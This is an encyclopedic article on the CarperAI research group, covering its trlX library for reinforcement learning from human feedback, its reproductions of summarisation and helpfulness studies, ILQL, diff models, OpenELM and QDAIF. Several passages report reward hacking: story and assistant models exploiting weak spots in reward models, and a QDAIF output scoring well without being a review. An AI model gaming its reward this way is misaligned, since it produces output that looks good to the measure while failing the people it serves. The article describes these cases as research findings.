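# CarperAI and its attempt to open up reinforcement learning from human feedback

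## How CarperAI began and why it wanted RLHF in the open

CarperAI was an open research group that worked on training language models with human feedback. Louis Castricato, a researcher in the volunteer collective EleutherAI, founded it in 2022. It soon joined Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and by 2024 most of its people had left. Its best-known work is trlX, a free software library for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI used to turn a raw language model into ChatGPT. The group also released a chatbot called StableVicuna and models that edit code, and it promised a large open model that would follow instructions.

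Developers pretrain a language model by running a very large body of writing through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it is good at guessing the next word or piece of a word. The model can then continue almost any passage, but it has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because questions on the internet are often followed by others. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes RLHF as a response to problems that are hard to specify. People can usually recognise a good answer more easily than they can write a rule for one.

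RLHF usually has three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the pretrained model further on examples of the responses they want. Next, they have the model write several responses to the same prompt, ask people which they prefer, and use these preferences to train a reward model that gives any response a single score. People compare responses instead of grading them because, according to Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, different people's grades are too inconsistent to use directly. The last stage is the reinforcement learning itself. The model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the model in limited steps towards higher scores. Developers also lower the score by a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities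 move away from those of the starting model. Without it, training can produce gibberish that scores well.

By early 2022 OpenAI had applied this recipe in InstructGPT. Human judges preferred the outputs of its RLHF models to those of models 100 times larger without RLHF. Outsiders could use InstructGPT only through an API, a paid connection to OpenAI's servers, so they could not inspect or retrain it. For anyone who wanted to try the method on their own model, the main open tool was TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), a small library by Leandro von Werra that was no longer maintained.

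### From judging stories to training models

Castricato came to RLHF through a project to judge stories automatically, described in *Cut the CARP* (Matiana, Smith and colleagues, 2021). Castricato oversaw the project and ran its evaluation. One half of the project's model, CARP, turns a story passage into a list of numbers, and the other half does the same for a critique. In each batch of 2,048 pairs, contrastive training moves a passage's numbers closer to those of its own critique and further from those of the others. A user can then write any critique, such as "Could use more visual imagery", and measure how well a new passage matches it. The training set held 1,378,696 pairs from more than 80,000 stories. The team masked every phrase that a critic had quoted from the story so that the model couldn't match pairs by spotting shared words.

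To test CARP, Matiana and colleagues paid 200 people to each read three of seven short stories and choose the fitting critiques from a list of nine. They then compared the distribution of human choices with the model's. On some stories the largest CARP, with 715 million parameters, reached a similarity of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. It did better than three set-ups of GPT-J, a general language model about eight times its size. The test was narrow, as Castricato has acknowledged, since it used only seven stories, supplied by colleagues. In *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, a 2024 Interconnects conversation with the researcher Nathan Lambert, he said the team had claimed agreement with human taste only for that carefully built test set and one slightly larger.

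EleutherAI developed the code further in magiCARP, a public repository that dates from 19 December 2021, according to Ecosyste.ms' *magiCARP*. By then EleutherAI was moving away from fiction. In the repository's introduction, it described its current CARP work as mainly about controllable code generation and promised preference learning "coming soon". The team would soon argue for openness, but it could not share the story data because the writers did not want their full texts made public. It left control of the dataset with the sites that had hosted it.

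The promised work on preference learning appeared in October 2022. In *Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues (2022) used CARP as the reward model. They took a 750-million-parameter version of GPT-2, trained it on five-sentence stories about everyday events, and used PPO to raise its CARP score for a chosen criterion. This first method was unreliable because CARP gave most stories middling scores. For some criteria the story model learned nothing, and for others it collapsed into text that exploited the score. To fix this, the team made the reward coarser. They sorted the critiques into clusters, picked six clearly separate themes, and retrained CARP to tell them apart, using about 1,000 examples of each. They trained a second version to sort characters into good, neutral and evil.

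Twenty-five people then read 44 story segments each and chose the theme or character type that fitted best. They picked the intended theme 61.5% of the time for the improved system, 53.3% for plain CARP and 48.9% for GPT-NeoX-20B, an EleutherAI model more than twenty times larger that had the criterion written into its prompt. For character types, the figures were 67.5% for the improved system and 46.0% for GPT-NeoX-20B. The readers were not asked which story was better, so Castricato and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as a preference for the small model. They do call the results an upper bound "of sorts", because the six themes were also the best separated ones. Still, the experiment had shown them that a small model trained on a learned reward could follow a request more reliably than a much larger one, and that the same training could wreck the model if the reward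 had a weak spot.

Castricato told Interconnects that when he first tried PPO for this kind of work, in 2021, the infrastructure did not exist, and he described TRL as an abandoned library full of bugs. The storytelling experiments did run on TRL, but they needed only about an hour on a single processor. Castricato and Alex Havrilla of Georgia Tech forked TRL, making a copy they could develop separately, and added support for DeepSpeed, software that spreads a training run over many processors. They planned to merge their changes back, but while working on EleutherAI's computing cluster they concluded that engineers at a company or laboratory would want something different. They rewrote the whole library as trlX and formed CarperAI around it. CarperAI's *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, the introduction to the code, still thanks von Werra for the original inspiration.

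According to EleutherAI's own history of the period, Castricato had finished a project on preference learning towards the end of 2021, felt confined by working in a single chat channel, and noticed that nobody in open source was attempting models like InstructGPT. He set out to build CarperAI in "mid spring 2022". Ecosyste.ms dates the public trlX repository to 3 October 2022, and the lab announced itself later that month, so CarperAI had probably existed for about half a year before most people heard of it.

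### Whose lab it was

Accounts of CarperAI's status conflict, sometimes within the same month. CarperAI's launch announcement described it as "the newest lab within the EleutherAI research collective" and called EleutherAI its parent organisation. TechTarget's *AI groups work to tune, release large language models* gave the same description and added that Stability AI supported EleutherAI. Raza Habib, chief executive of the partner company Humanloop, called the lab a subsidiary of Stability in *Humanloop partners with Stability AI to build the first open-source InstructGPT*. CarperAI has the label "non-profit" on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. EleutherAI, looking back after about two years, listed Castricato's group among three that had left to start their own organisations.

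These labels partly reflect different stages in the lab's history. By Castricato's account, the lab developed on EleutherAI's cluster and then joined Stability AI, and staff records are consistent with this. *trlX* (2023) lists three authors with both CarperAI and Stability AI as affiliations. Castricato's biographical note in the paper lists his former posts as head of large language models at Stability AI and team lead at CarperAI. The "non-profit" label is harder to reconcile with this history. It may describe how the group saw its purpose, but it is weak evidence of a separate charity, and none of these accounts names one.

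CarperAI's resources are clearer than its legal form. Habib wrote that the planned open model would train on Stability's supercomputer, and Stability announced $101 million in new funding that same week. By EleutherAI's count, CarperAI had 13 full-time staff and more than 40 volunteers about eight months after it started. Its Hugging Face page lists 49 team members, but these are accounts and don't show how many people were paid. The budget is not public. On this evidence, CarperAI began as an EleutherAI project and worked like one, but came to depend on Stability for money and computing power.

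EleutherAI did its research openly on Discord, a group-chat service, where anyone could read along and join in, and CarperAI recruited the same way. CarperAI put its code on GitHub and its models and datasets on Hugging Face. Unlike the EleutherAI of 2021, it paid people. EleutherAI's leaders had learned that volunteers rarely do dull work for long, and that the skills they picked up soon earned them well-paid jobs elsewhere. In the 2024 interview, Lambert mentioned that CarperAI had also done private RLHF work for industry under non-disclosure agreements, and Castricato did not dispute it.

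CarperAI was both a partner and a competitor of Hugging Face, the company that runs the site and later revived TRL. Hugging Face agreed to host the promised model. In December 2022, just over a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Lambert and von Werra wrote *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with Castricato and Havrilla. It explained the method to a newly curious public, and Lambert has since said that Castricato supplied most of the information. The four estimated that a typical reward model needs around 50,000 labelled comparisons, which is probably more than academic laboratories could afford. They also noted that the only large, general-purpose set of preference data available to the public came from Anthropic.

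### The argument for opening RLHF

In 2022, CarperAI believed, roughly, that RLHF made language models safer and more useful, but that only a few companies had the skill and resources to do it. It reasoned that if others had working tools and trained models, they could study the method, find its faults and build on it, and society would depend less on what those companies chose to disclose.

CarperAI had better evidence that RLHF made models more useful than that it made them safer. Its launch announcement said that RLHF "dramatically reduces these risks", meaning misinformation and social bias, and The Decoder repeated the sentence in *CarperAI wants to bring a more secure open source alternative to GPT-3*. Judges did prefer the outputs, but a preference for an answer is weaker evidence that the answer is true or fair. The same announcement called the method "a partial solution", and in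 the December explainer the lab's members warned that models trained this way still produce harmful or false text. In *trlX*, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) wrote that such models remain "prone to hallucination and bias" and called for more research on remedies. That admission weakens the claim about safety, but it gives outsiders a better reason to want access, because a method with known faults needs more people examining it.

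In 2022, RLHF was largely limited to a few companies, partly because PPO is difficult to run on large models. Havrilla and colleagues noted that it requires three copies of the model in memory. An open library helps with that but doesn't lower the price of human labels, which is why CarperAI brought in Humanloop and the data-labelling company Scale AI for its own model.

CarperAI's expectation that wider access would improve research rests on a conviction it inherited from EleutherAI, which holds that decisions about such technology should not belong only to "the employees of a handful of companies" and that independent researchers must be able to study it. Whether open tools serve that end depends on who uses them. Castricato told Interconnects that he had designed trlX for enterprises with engineering teams and perhaps a thousand processors. After ChatGPT, most of the people who asked for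 help were bloggers and hobbyists with small models, and he had little time for them. Will McKeon-White, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told TechTarget that open release widens the pool of testers, but that someone has to provide the oversight that keeps bad actors from misusing the models.

The sharper dispute within AI safety was over whether work on RLHF had helped at all or had mainly sped up products. Paul Christiano, one of the method's originators, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023). He argued that researchers needed to get the simplest approach working before they could study harder ones, and that holding it back would have hidden what models could already do and made later progress more abrupt. Andrea Miotti took the other side in a co-written post, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (February 2023). He was then at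 Conjecture, which two of EleutherAI's founders had left to start. He argued that anyone who sees a serious chance of catastrophe needs far stronger justification than arguments like Christiano's for speeding up public progress. CarperAI's part in this was limited because OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all had RLHF before trlX existed, so the lab could change only who else had it. But trlX was built for enterprises and was bound to speed up some products, so Miotti's objection applies to it at least to that extent.

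By 2024 Castricato was also arguing for openness on different grounds, concerning whose values a model reflects. He told Interconnects about a discussion of Anthropic's public preference data with an EleutherAI member who, as he remembered it, was South African. The data contained many signs of American writers but none of South African ones. If both are safe, he asked, "who are we to say that one opinion is better than the other"? He wanted models that could take each person's rules and behave accordingly. Lambert suggested that open tools might let users keep most of a company's published principles and drop the one they disliked, and Castricato agreed that this was part of what he was building at his new start-up, Synth Labs. This approach still requires preference data from the people concerned. Castricato said that hardly any such work existed for Korean users, and that companies such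 as Naver and Samsung kept what there was to themselves.

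## The trlX library and its reproductions of published RLHF results

To show that trlX worked, CarperAI used it to repeat two earlier RLHF studies whose preference data was public. In one, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI had trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In the other, Anthropic had trained a helpful assistant. CarperAI's summarisation work is easier to follow because Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, an online tutorial from early 2023, goes through the code for every stage.

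### From Reddit posts to a trained model

The first dataset holds 129,722 Reddit posts, each with a human-written summary. OpenAI had chosen posts from forums that general readers could follow, with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). CarperAI used 116,722 of the posts for supervised fine-tuning of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and held back the rest for validation and testing. It kept the version of the model with the best ROUGE score, which measures how much wording a summary shares with the human one.

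For the reward model, CarperAI used OpenAI's records of which of two summaries a paid labeller had preferred. There were 92,858 of these for training and 83,797 for validation. CarperAI started from the fine-tuned GPT-J and replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, the score r. Training then adjusted the model to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

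Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the preferred summary scores 1.2 and the other 0.4, the difference is 0.8, its sigmoid is about 0.69, and the loss is about 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be about 1.17, and the correction to the model would be larger.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. The reward model may therefore score every summary of one post far above every summary of another, whatever their quality. This makes the raw scores a noisy training signal. To correct for this, CarperAI also scored the human-written summary of each post and subtracted that score from the new summary's. If the new summary scores 1.2 and the human one 0.9, the normalised score is 0.3.

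In the PPO stage, the reward for each new summary is the normalised score less the KL penalty:

reward = (r_model − r_human) − β log(p_new / p_SFT)

Here p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole summary, and p_SFT is the probability under the fine-tuned model it started from. β sets the strength of the penalty, and Havrilla and colleagues used 0.005. If a summary has 40 tokens and each is now 1.65 times as likely as before, the logarithm of the ratio is about 20, the penalty is 0.1, and the reward falls from 0.3 to 0.2.

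PPO also needs a value model, which predicts at each token how much reward will follow. The algorithm makes a token more likely if the result was better than predicted and less likely if it was worse. CarperAI trained on each batch of summaries four times, then generated new ones with the updated model.

After PPO, the model's ROUGE scores fell, as they had in OpenAI's study. A summary can be better without sharing more words with the human-written one, so CarperAI needed people to judge the result. For their paper, Havrilla and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of 440 million to 20 billion parameters. Annotators compared each PPO model's summaries with those of the supervised model of the same size. At 6 billion and 20 billion parameters, the PPO models had win rates above 70%.

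The paper describes this as comparable to the original work, but the OpenAI figure it plots is a win rate against human-written summaries, which is a different baseline. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) provides a closer check from outside the lab. It trained CarperAI's released supervised model further with PPO and had people compare summaries from the two models. They preferred the PPO summaries about 57% of the time. That supports the direction of CarperAI's result, though the margin was smaller and CarperAI did not do the training run.

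### Making PPO cheaper

PPO needs memory for the model in training, a frozen copy of it for the KL penalty, the reward model and often a separate value model. Generation is also slow, because a language model has to run once for every token it writes. Havrilla and colleagues found that generation could take ten times as long as a training pass over the same text. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that generation took 80% of the training time for a 7-billion-parameter model.

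CarperAI saved memory with a design called Hydra, which DeepMind had used before. Hydra freezes the lower layers of the model and trains only the upper ones. Since the frozen layers don't change, the trained model and the reference copy can share them, and only the upper layers need duplicating. On a simple task, writing text with positive sentiment, CarperAI could freeze about half the layers before the best achievable reward dropped. For the larger models, this saved nearly half the memory.

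Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are another way to save memory. They leave the original weights unchanged and learn a small correction to each weight matrix, formed from two much thinner matrices. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has nearly 17 million entries, but the smallest possible correction needs only 8,192 numbers. Also on the sentiment task, Havrilla and colleagues used LoRA to train 0.03% of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which cut memory use to a third. An earlier release note, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, gives a smaller saving of about 30%. By combining such methods, a user could run RLHF on a medium-sized model with a single consumer graphics card.

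To speed up generation, CarperAI let users set one batch size for generating responses and another for training on them. Generation needs less memory per response, so the processors can handle more responses at once. For models above 20 billion parameters, CarperAI added a second version of the training code built on NVIDIA's NeMo software, which can split both individual layers and the stack of layers across many processors. The February 2023 release, *CarperAI/trlx* by von Werra, Tow and colleagues (2023), added NeMo support only for ILQL, the library's alternative to PPO. The last release added it for PPO.

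### ILQL, or learning without new responses

Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) learns from a fixed collection of texts, each with a reward, so it doesn't generate text during training. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues developed it at Berkeley, described it in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022), and tested it on the smallest GPT-2.

The method adds two kinds of output to a language model, called Q and V. At any point in a text, Q estimates the future reward for each possible next token, and V estimates the future reward from that point in general. Training moves Q towards the immediate reward plus V for the text after that token, so a reward at the end of a response gradually affects the estimates for the tokens that led to it.

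V moves towards Q in turn, but the loss penalises V more for being too low than for being too high. V therefore settles near the value of the better continuations in the data, instead of the average one. Another term lowers Q for tokens that are not in the data, since the data gives no evidence of their value.

When the trained model generates text, the software adds a multiple of Q − V to the logarithm of each token's ordinary probability and rescales the results. If two tokens each have a 50% probability and their Q − V values are 0.5 and −0.5, a multiplier of 1 raises the first token's probability to 73%.

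CarperAI gave every preferred response a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1. This worked better than using scores from a reward model, probably because the reward model sometimes scored the rejected response higher. On Anthropic's data, the best reward model matched the human choice only 72% of the time. The +1 and −1 labels also remove the need to train a reward model, although they don't show when one preferred response is much better than another.

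On the summarisation task, ILQL did slightly worse than PPO. Its summaries were shorter than even the supervised model's, yet annotators often preferred them because they covered the key points better. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, a 20-billion-parameter ILQL model reached its best reward in 156 minutes on 32 processors, or 28 minutes on 16 with adapters. Adapters thus cut the computation from about 83 processor-hours to 7.5, with almost the same reward. These times are good evidence that adapters save computation, but weaker evidence for the paper's claim that ILQL needs a "fraction" of the computation PPO does, because Havrilla and colleagues give no matching PPO time. ILQL does, however, skip the slowest part of PPO training.

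### The helpfulness results and the "alignment tax"

For the second reproduction, CarperAI trained assistants with 160 million to 20 billion parameters on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. It added prompts written by an OpenAI model, which brought the PPO training set to 200,000. People preferred the PPO model to the supervised one at least 60% of the time at every size, and ILQL did about as well. But PPO needed large batches, and training had to be stopped early because the model would otherwise begin to exploit errors in the reward model.

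The outside researchers had less success with an assistant that CarperAI had released, a 6-billion-parameter PPO model from trlX's Anthropic example. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that, with GPT-4 as the judge, they found no prompt or sampling setting that made it better than an untuned model less than half its size. This doesn't directly contradict the human win rates, since the judges and opponents were different and the released model may not be the one in CarperAI's paper. But a user who downloaded the model could not count on the improvement that CarperAI's paper reports.

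Havrilla and colleagues also used these models to study the "alignment tax", the loss of general ability that can follow training on human preferences. They concluded that it comes mainly from supervised fine-tuning, because models trained with PPO alone lost much less on standard benchmarks. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the 20-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.259 to 0.041 after supervised fine-tuning, but only to 0.227 after PPO alone.

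On LAMBADA, where a model must predict the last word of a passage, the same model's score fell from 0.72 to 0.618 after PPO alone. That drop is too large to fit the paper's remark that reinforcement learning "negligibly impacts benchmark scores". Supervised fine-tuning lowered the score more, to 0.505. The 6.9-billion-parameter model, however, improved on LAMBADA with PPO alone.

The comparison was also uneven. The paper lists a learning rate for supervised fine-tuning ten times that for PPO, so each step could change the model more. PPO also used a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point, and froze most of the model's layers. The experiment therefore shows that CarperAI's supervised recipe degraded the model, but not that supervised fine-tuning does so in general. To test the general claim, the lab would have had to let both methods change the model by the same amount, or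 at least try lower learning rates for supervised fine-tuning.

### How large trlX could go

Havrilla and colleagues say that trlX supports models "up to and exceeding 70 billion parameters" and that they used it to train models of up to 70 billion. The largest models judged by people had 20 billion parameters. Above that, the paper gives only training speeds, for models of 30 billion and 66 billion parameters, and CarperAI froze half the parameters of the 66-billion model. So the code could run at nearly the advertised size, but there is no published evidence that it produced a better model at that size.

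Castricato told Interconnects that PPO at 70 billion parameters or more typically took about 100 processors, and that the team had to train the value model separately before it could start on the main model. The worst problem was that trlX used different software to generate responses than to train the model. It had to copy the new weights across quickly after each update, and Castricato did not think the team ever found an effective way to do so.

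Other groups soon solved this problem. *NeMo-Aligner* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) described a system from NVIDIA that keeps the generation software loaded and replaces its weights in place. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the update took roughly two to four seconds per training step. Hu and colleagues' OpenRLHF uses the fast generation library vLLM, and copying the weights of a model that size took about 2.5% of the total time. Development of trlX had stopped by the time these solutions appeared.

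### Competitors and the move to DPO

In a December 2023 paper, Havrilla and colleagues called trlX the most complete open library for RLHF. TRL could not split a model across processors as efficiently as trlX. Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat lacked an offline method but was slightly faster than trlX in CarperAI's own comparison.

| Model size (parameters) | DeepSpeed-Chat, samples per second per processor | trlX, samples per second per processor |
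|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| 30 billion | 0.14 (adapters) | 0.12 |
| 66 billion | 0.076 (adapters) | 0.043 (half the parameters frozen) |

trlX was 5% to 7% slower than DeepSpeed-Chat on the two smaller models. The larger ones are harder to compare because DeepSpeed-Chat was training only adapters and trlX was doing more work. Microsoft's developers had concentrated on generation, and in *DeepSpeed-Chat* (2023) they reported generating up to nine times as fast as Hugging Face's software. OpenRLHF later ran 1.8 to 2.5 times as fast as a version of DeepSpeed-Chat that Hu and colleagues had tuned themselves. It gave each of the four models its own processors, which left more memory free for generation. Hu and colleagues did not test trlX, but it was probably well behind by then, since it had already been slightly slower than DeepSpeed-Chat in 2023.

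Speed at this scale mattered little to hobbyists, who mostly had one or two graphics cards. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, drew them away from trlX. DPO trains a model directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no generation during training. In the summarisation test that used CarperAI's supervised model, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's did so 57% of the time. TRL added DPO, while trlX's list of algorithms stayed at PPO and ILQL.

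Castricato came to think that PPO "just doesn't make sense for random hackers". To get it to work, he advised launching around 300 runs, stopping about 99% of them early and keeping the few that looked promising. DPO gave most of the benefit with roughly the same compute as ordinary fine-tuning, which people already did at home.

Castricato was more regretful about ILQL, which offered a similar way to avoid PPO a year before DPO. He believed that if it had come out a week after ChatGPT, everyone would have used it instead. Timing may have played some part, but trlX already included ILQL when ChatGPT arrived, and ILQL did not become the standard even as the library's popularity "exploded". He granted that DPO was simpler and that ILQL had some stability problems. An ILQL model also needs its extra outputs and special generation code, whereas DPO produces an ordinary language model that any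 standard software can run.

### What became of the library

The last release of trlX, version 0.7.0, probably came out in June 2023, the date on Havrilla and colleagues' software citation. The code last changed on 8 January 2024, and Good First Issue's *Repository Issues* still showed that date in July 2026. By Ecosyste.ms' count, 57 contributors had made 337 changes and more than 4,600 users had starred the project. In the year before that count, users raised seven issues and nobody replied to any of them.

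trlX's influence is easiest to see in research from 2023 and 2024. The DPO experiments used its code and its summarisation model. Shen and colleagues named it, TRL and DeepSpeed-Chat as the most notable earlier tools, and called the three "an excellent starting point" for usability and features. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), researchers using Hugging Face's processors repeated the OpenAI summarisation study that trlX had already reproduced, with more attention to the small choices that PPO depends on.

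Online training has since become popular again through reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. A program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests, so training needs no human labels or reward model. The model still has to generate responses during training, so fast generation and weight copying matter again. Many teams now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt and so needs no value model.

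TRL, OpenRLHF and verl appear to be the leading open libraries for this work in 2026. SourcePulse's *trl by huggingface* lists GRPO among TRL's methods and counted 214 proposed code changes in one month. OpenRLHF was still receiving updates in July 2026, according to beam (2026). *PlexRL* (2026), a paper on running this kind of training across a cluster, cites HybridFlow, the design behind verl. In 2025, NVIDIA dropped NeMo-Aligner, its successor to trlX, in favour of a new library, NeMo RL.

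CarperAI had made an early start on this. trlX users could supply any function as the reward, and version 0.3 included an unfinished example in which a model learned to write programs using feedback from a code interpreter.

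## Evolutionary search with language models: diff models, OpenELM and QDAIF

From late 2022, CarperAI also worked on evolutionary search, in which software repeatedly makes variants of existing solutions, tests them and keeps the good ones. CarperAI used a language model to make the variants. The search improved the collection of solutions, usually without changing the model's parameters.

The idea came from OpenAI's *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022). Researchers had long evolved computer programs by changing code at random, but a random change to working code usually breaks it. Lehman and colleagues instead used a diff model, a language model trained to edit existing code to match a description of the change. It had learned from human programmers' edits, so its changes were more likely to make sense.

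They compared random changes with the diff model on 4-Parity, a short function that checks whether four bits contain an odd number of ones. They put up to five bugs into it and gave each method one step to repair them all. With five bugs, random changes failed in all 100,000 attempts, while the diff model sometimes succeeded.

The main experiment evolved Python programs that each describe a two-dimensional robot made of weights and springs. A simulator measured how far each robot travelled, and the search kept the best robot for each combination of height, width and mass. A run of about a million attempts, starting from one crude program, typically found robots for most of the 1,728 combinations. The team then used these programs to train a model that could design a robot for a given terrain.

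OpenAI did not release its diff models. By January 2023 Joel Lehman, the paper's first author, was working with CarperAI on open ones.

### The diff models

CarperAI's first diff model had 350 million parameters and was online by 25 November 2022, when HyperionHF edited its description (*Update README.md*, 2022). CarperAI meant it for prototypes and did not evaluate it.

The main release followed on 27 January 2023, with models of 350 million, 2 billion and 6 billion parameters. According to CarperAI's *Diff Models* (2023), all three started from CodeGen, Salesforce's series of code-writing models. The team trained them on edits from GitHub and the accompanying commit messages, the short notes in which programmers describe their changes. It kept only projects with at least 100 stars and permissive licences, in 22 languages, which left 19 million commits. After the team removed files too long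 for the models to read, about 1.09 billion tokens remained.

Each training example gave the file's name, its old contents, the commit message and the change, in that order. A user supplies the first three and the model writes the change. Suppose a function should compute the area of a rectangle but adds the sides. Given the message "Fix incorrect binary operator", the model should write:

```
-    return width + height
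+    return width * height
```

The minus sign marks a line to delete and the plus sign a line to add. The user can also specify line numbers to control where the change goes.

A language model normally learns to predict all of its training text, which here would include the old file and the message. CarperAI got better results when it counted only errors in the change itself, as Lehman and colleagues had done. It also tried cutting each file down to the lines around the change, so that 95% of the data would fit instead of about half. That model was significantly worse, probably because its input no longer included the code that a change depended on.

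CarperAI tested the models on 4-Parity, where they did about as well as the original CodeGen models, except for the smallest, which did better. It also tested them on 1,000 real and artificial bugs from GitHub projects. Each model had one attempt per bug, and a fix counted only if it matched the correct code exactly.

| Model size (parameters) | Original CodeGen | Diff model, trained on the whole text | Diff model, trained only on the change |
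|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| 2 billion | 3.8% | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| 6 billion | 4.5% | 2.3% | 4.8% |

Training only on the change roughly doubled the success rate. But the best diff model fixed 48 bugs and CodeGen fixed 45, a difference that could easily be due to chance. CarperAI had the impression that its larger diff models did better on long functions and that diff models gave more varied code when the prompt changed. Variety would matter more for evolutionary search than a few extra repairs, but CarperAI published no measurements of it.

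CarperAI's *Diff-Codegen-6B v2 Model Card* describes the largest model as an experimental research artefact and advises against commercial use. It warns that code the model generates might delete files or contain security holes, and recommends running it in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer.

### OpenELM and the search loop

CarperAI built such a sandbox into OpenELM, its free Python library for evolutionary search with language models. It works with open models and commercial ones such as OpenAI's. Apple's language models of the same name, which Mehta, Sekhavat and colleagues introduced in *OpenELM* (2024), are unrelated.

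*OpenELM*, CarperAI's introduction to the code, describes a search with three main parts. The environment defines the task, including how to create the first solutions and measure their quality and differences. The mutation model runs a language model to produce new solutions, and the selection algorithm decides which ones to keep. In the robot task, the software picks a program from the collection, has the language model alter it, and runs the result in the simulator. It then compares the new robot with the best existing one of similar size and mass.

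The main selection algorithm is MAP-Elites, a form of quality-diversity search, which looks for many good solutions that differ from one another, instead of one best solution. MAP-Elites divides the possible solutions into a grid of cells and keeps the best one it has found for each cell. Suppose the solutions are opinion pieces about vegetables, with quality scores from 0 to 1, and the grid has four cells for sentiment:

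| Step | Very negative | Fairly negative | Fairly positive | Very positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.6 | empty | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| A fairly negative text scores 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | empty | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| A fairly positive text scores 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| A very positive text scores 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

The text scoring 0.7 replaces the one scoring 0.6, which raises the total, called the QD score, by 0.1. MAP-Elites keeps the text scoring 0.3 because its cell was empty, but discards the one scoring 0.75 because its cell already holds a higher-scoring text. Keeping weak but unusual solutions can also help the search later, since a variant of one may be the best solution for a different cell.

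OpenELM attracted less attention than trlX. Ecosyste.ms' April 2026 record of the repository shows 731 stars, about a sixth of trlX's total, and no code changes for more than two years.

### Language Model Crossover

A diff model alters one program at a time. *Language Model Crossover* (Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) instead combined several solutions, without training a special model. Lehman and Herbie Bradley of the University of Cambridge worked on it for CarperAI, alongside researchers from Cognizant, Autodesk and two American universities.

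The method relies on language models' ability to continue a pattern. The software picks a few solutions as parents and lists them in a prompt, and the model continues the list. If the parents are 110111, 111101 and 111011, a likely next line is another six-digit string made mostly of ones, such as 111110. The software keeps any valid new lines as children and tests them like other candidates.

Meyerson and colleagues began with strings of this kind. Three parents were enough to produce new, valid strings reliably, and the children resembled their parents. The method reached a target string of ten ones in 16 of 20 runs. A standard method, which cuts two strings at the same point and joins the pieces, reached it in all 20.

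The other four experiments used material for which simple cutting and joining is less suitable, or at least less natural:

- **Formulas.** The team searched for a formula to fit 5,300 data points and got results comparable to those of gplearn, a popular tool for the job. The language model had trained on scientific papers, and a general model of similar size did worse. Each run took about 100 hours on one graphics card.
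- **Sentences.** The search made three gloomy quotations more cheerful while trying to stay close to the originals. It beat a control that used only the original quotations as parents, but the sentences furthest from the originals were often repetitive.
- **Image prompts.** The aim was to make an image generator produce the reddest, greenest or bluest picture. Crossover beat cutting and joining, but only if the prompt also contained an instruction. An instruction without parents did much worse, so the method needed both.
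- **Robots.** Using OpenELM's robot task, the team found that about 30% of the programs from the largest CodeGen model it tried were valid. Adding parents generally made the robots more varied.

Meyerson and colleagues used ordinary CodeGen models for the robots instead of CarperAI's diff models. Lehman and colleagues had already found in 2022 that a well-prompted code model could beat their diff model on 4-Parity. Crossover gave researchers another reason not to train a special model. An updated version of the crossover paper lists twelve other papers from 2023 that combine language models with evolutionary search.

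### QDAIF and the AI judge

A simple program can't measure how good a story is the way a simulator can measure how far a robot walks. Castricato's team had trained CARP specifically to evaluate stories. Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback (QDAIF) instead prompts a general language model to evaluate them and uses its answers to run MAP-Elites.

CarperAI published the first results in a blog post in May 2023. An edited version from the German AI company Aleph Alpha, *Quality Diversity through AI Feedback*, adds tests that the company ran on its own models. In one test, the search evolved reviews of the film *Die Hard*. The quality score measured how close a text was in meaning to the phrase "Movie review for the film 'Die Hard'". After 500 steps, one cell contained the text "This is review for the movie Die Hard.", which scored well but wasn't a review.

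Aleph Alpha described the work as a collaboration with CarperAI and Stability AI, and credited Bradley and Lehman with leading it. The full paper, *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023), has ten authors. Five worked on it at Aleph Alpha, though one had since moved to Stability AI. Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune were at the University of British Columbia. Lehman, Clune and Kenneth Stanley, a co-author of *Evolution through Large Models*, started the project. Bradley wrote the base library and set up the poetry experiment, while Andrew Dai of Aleph Alpha set up the opinion and story experiments and ran the human study.

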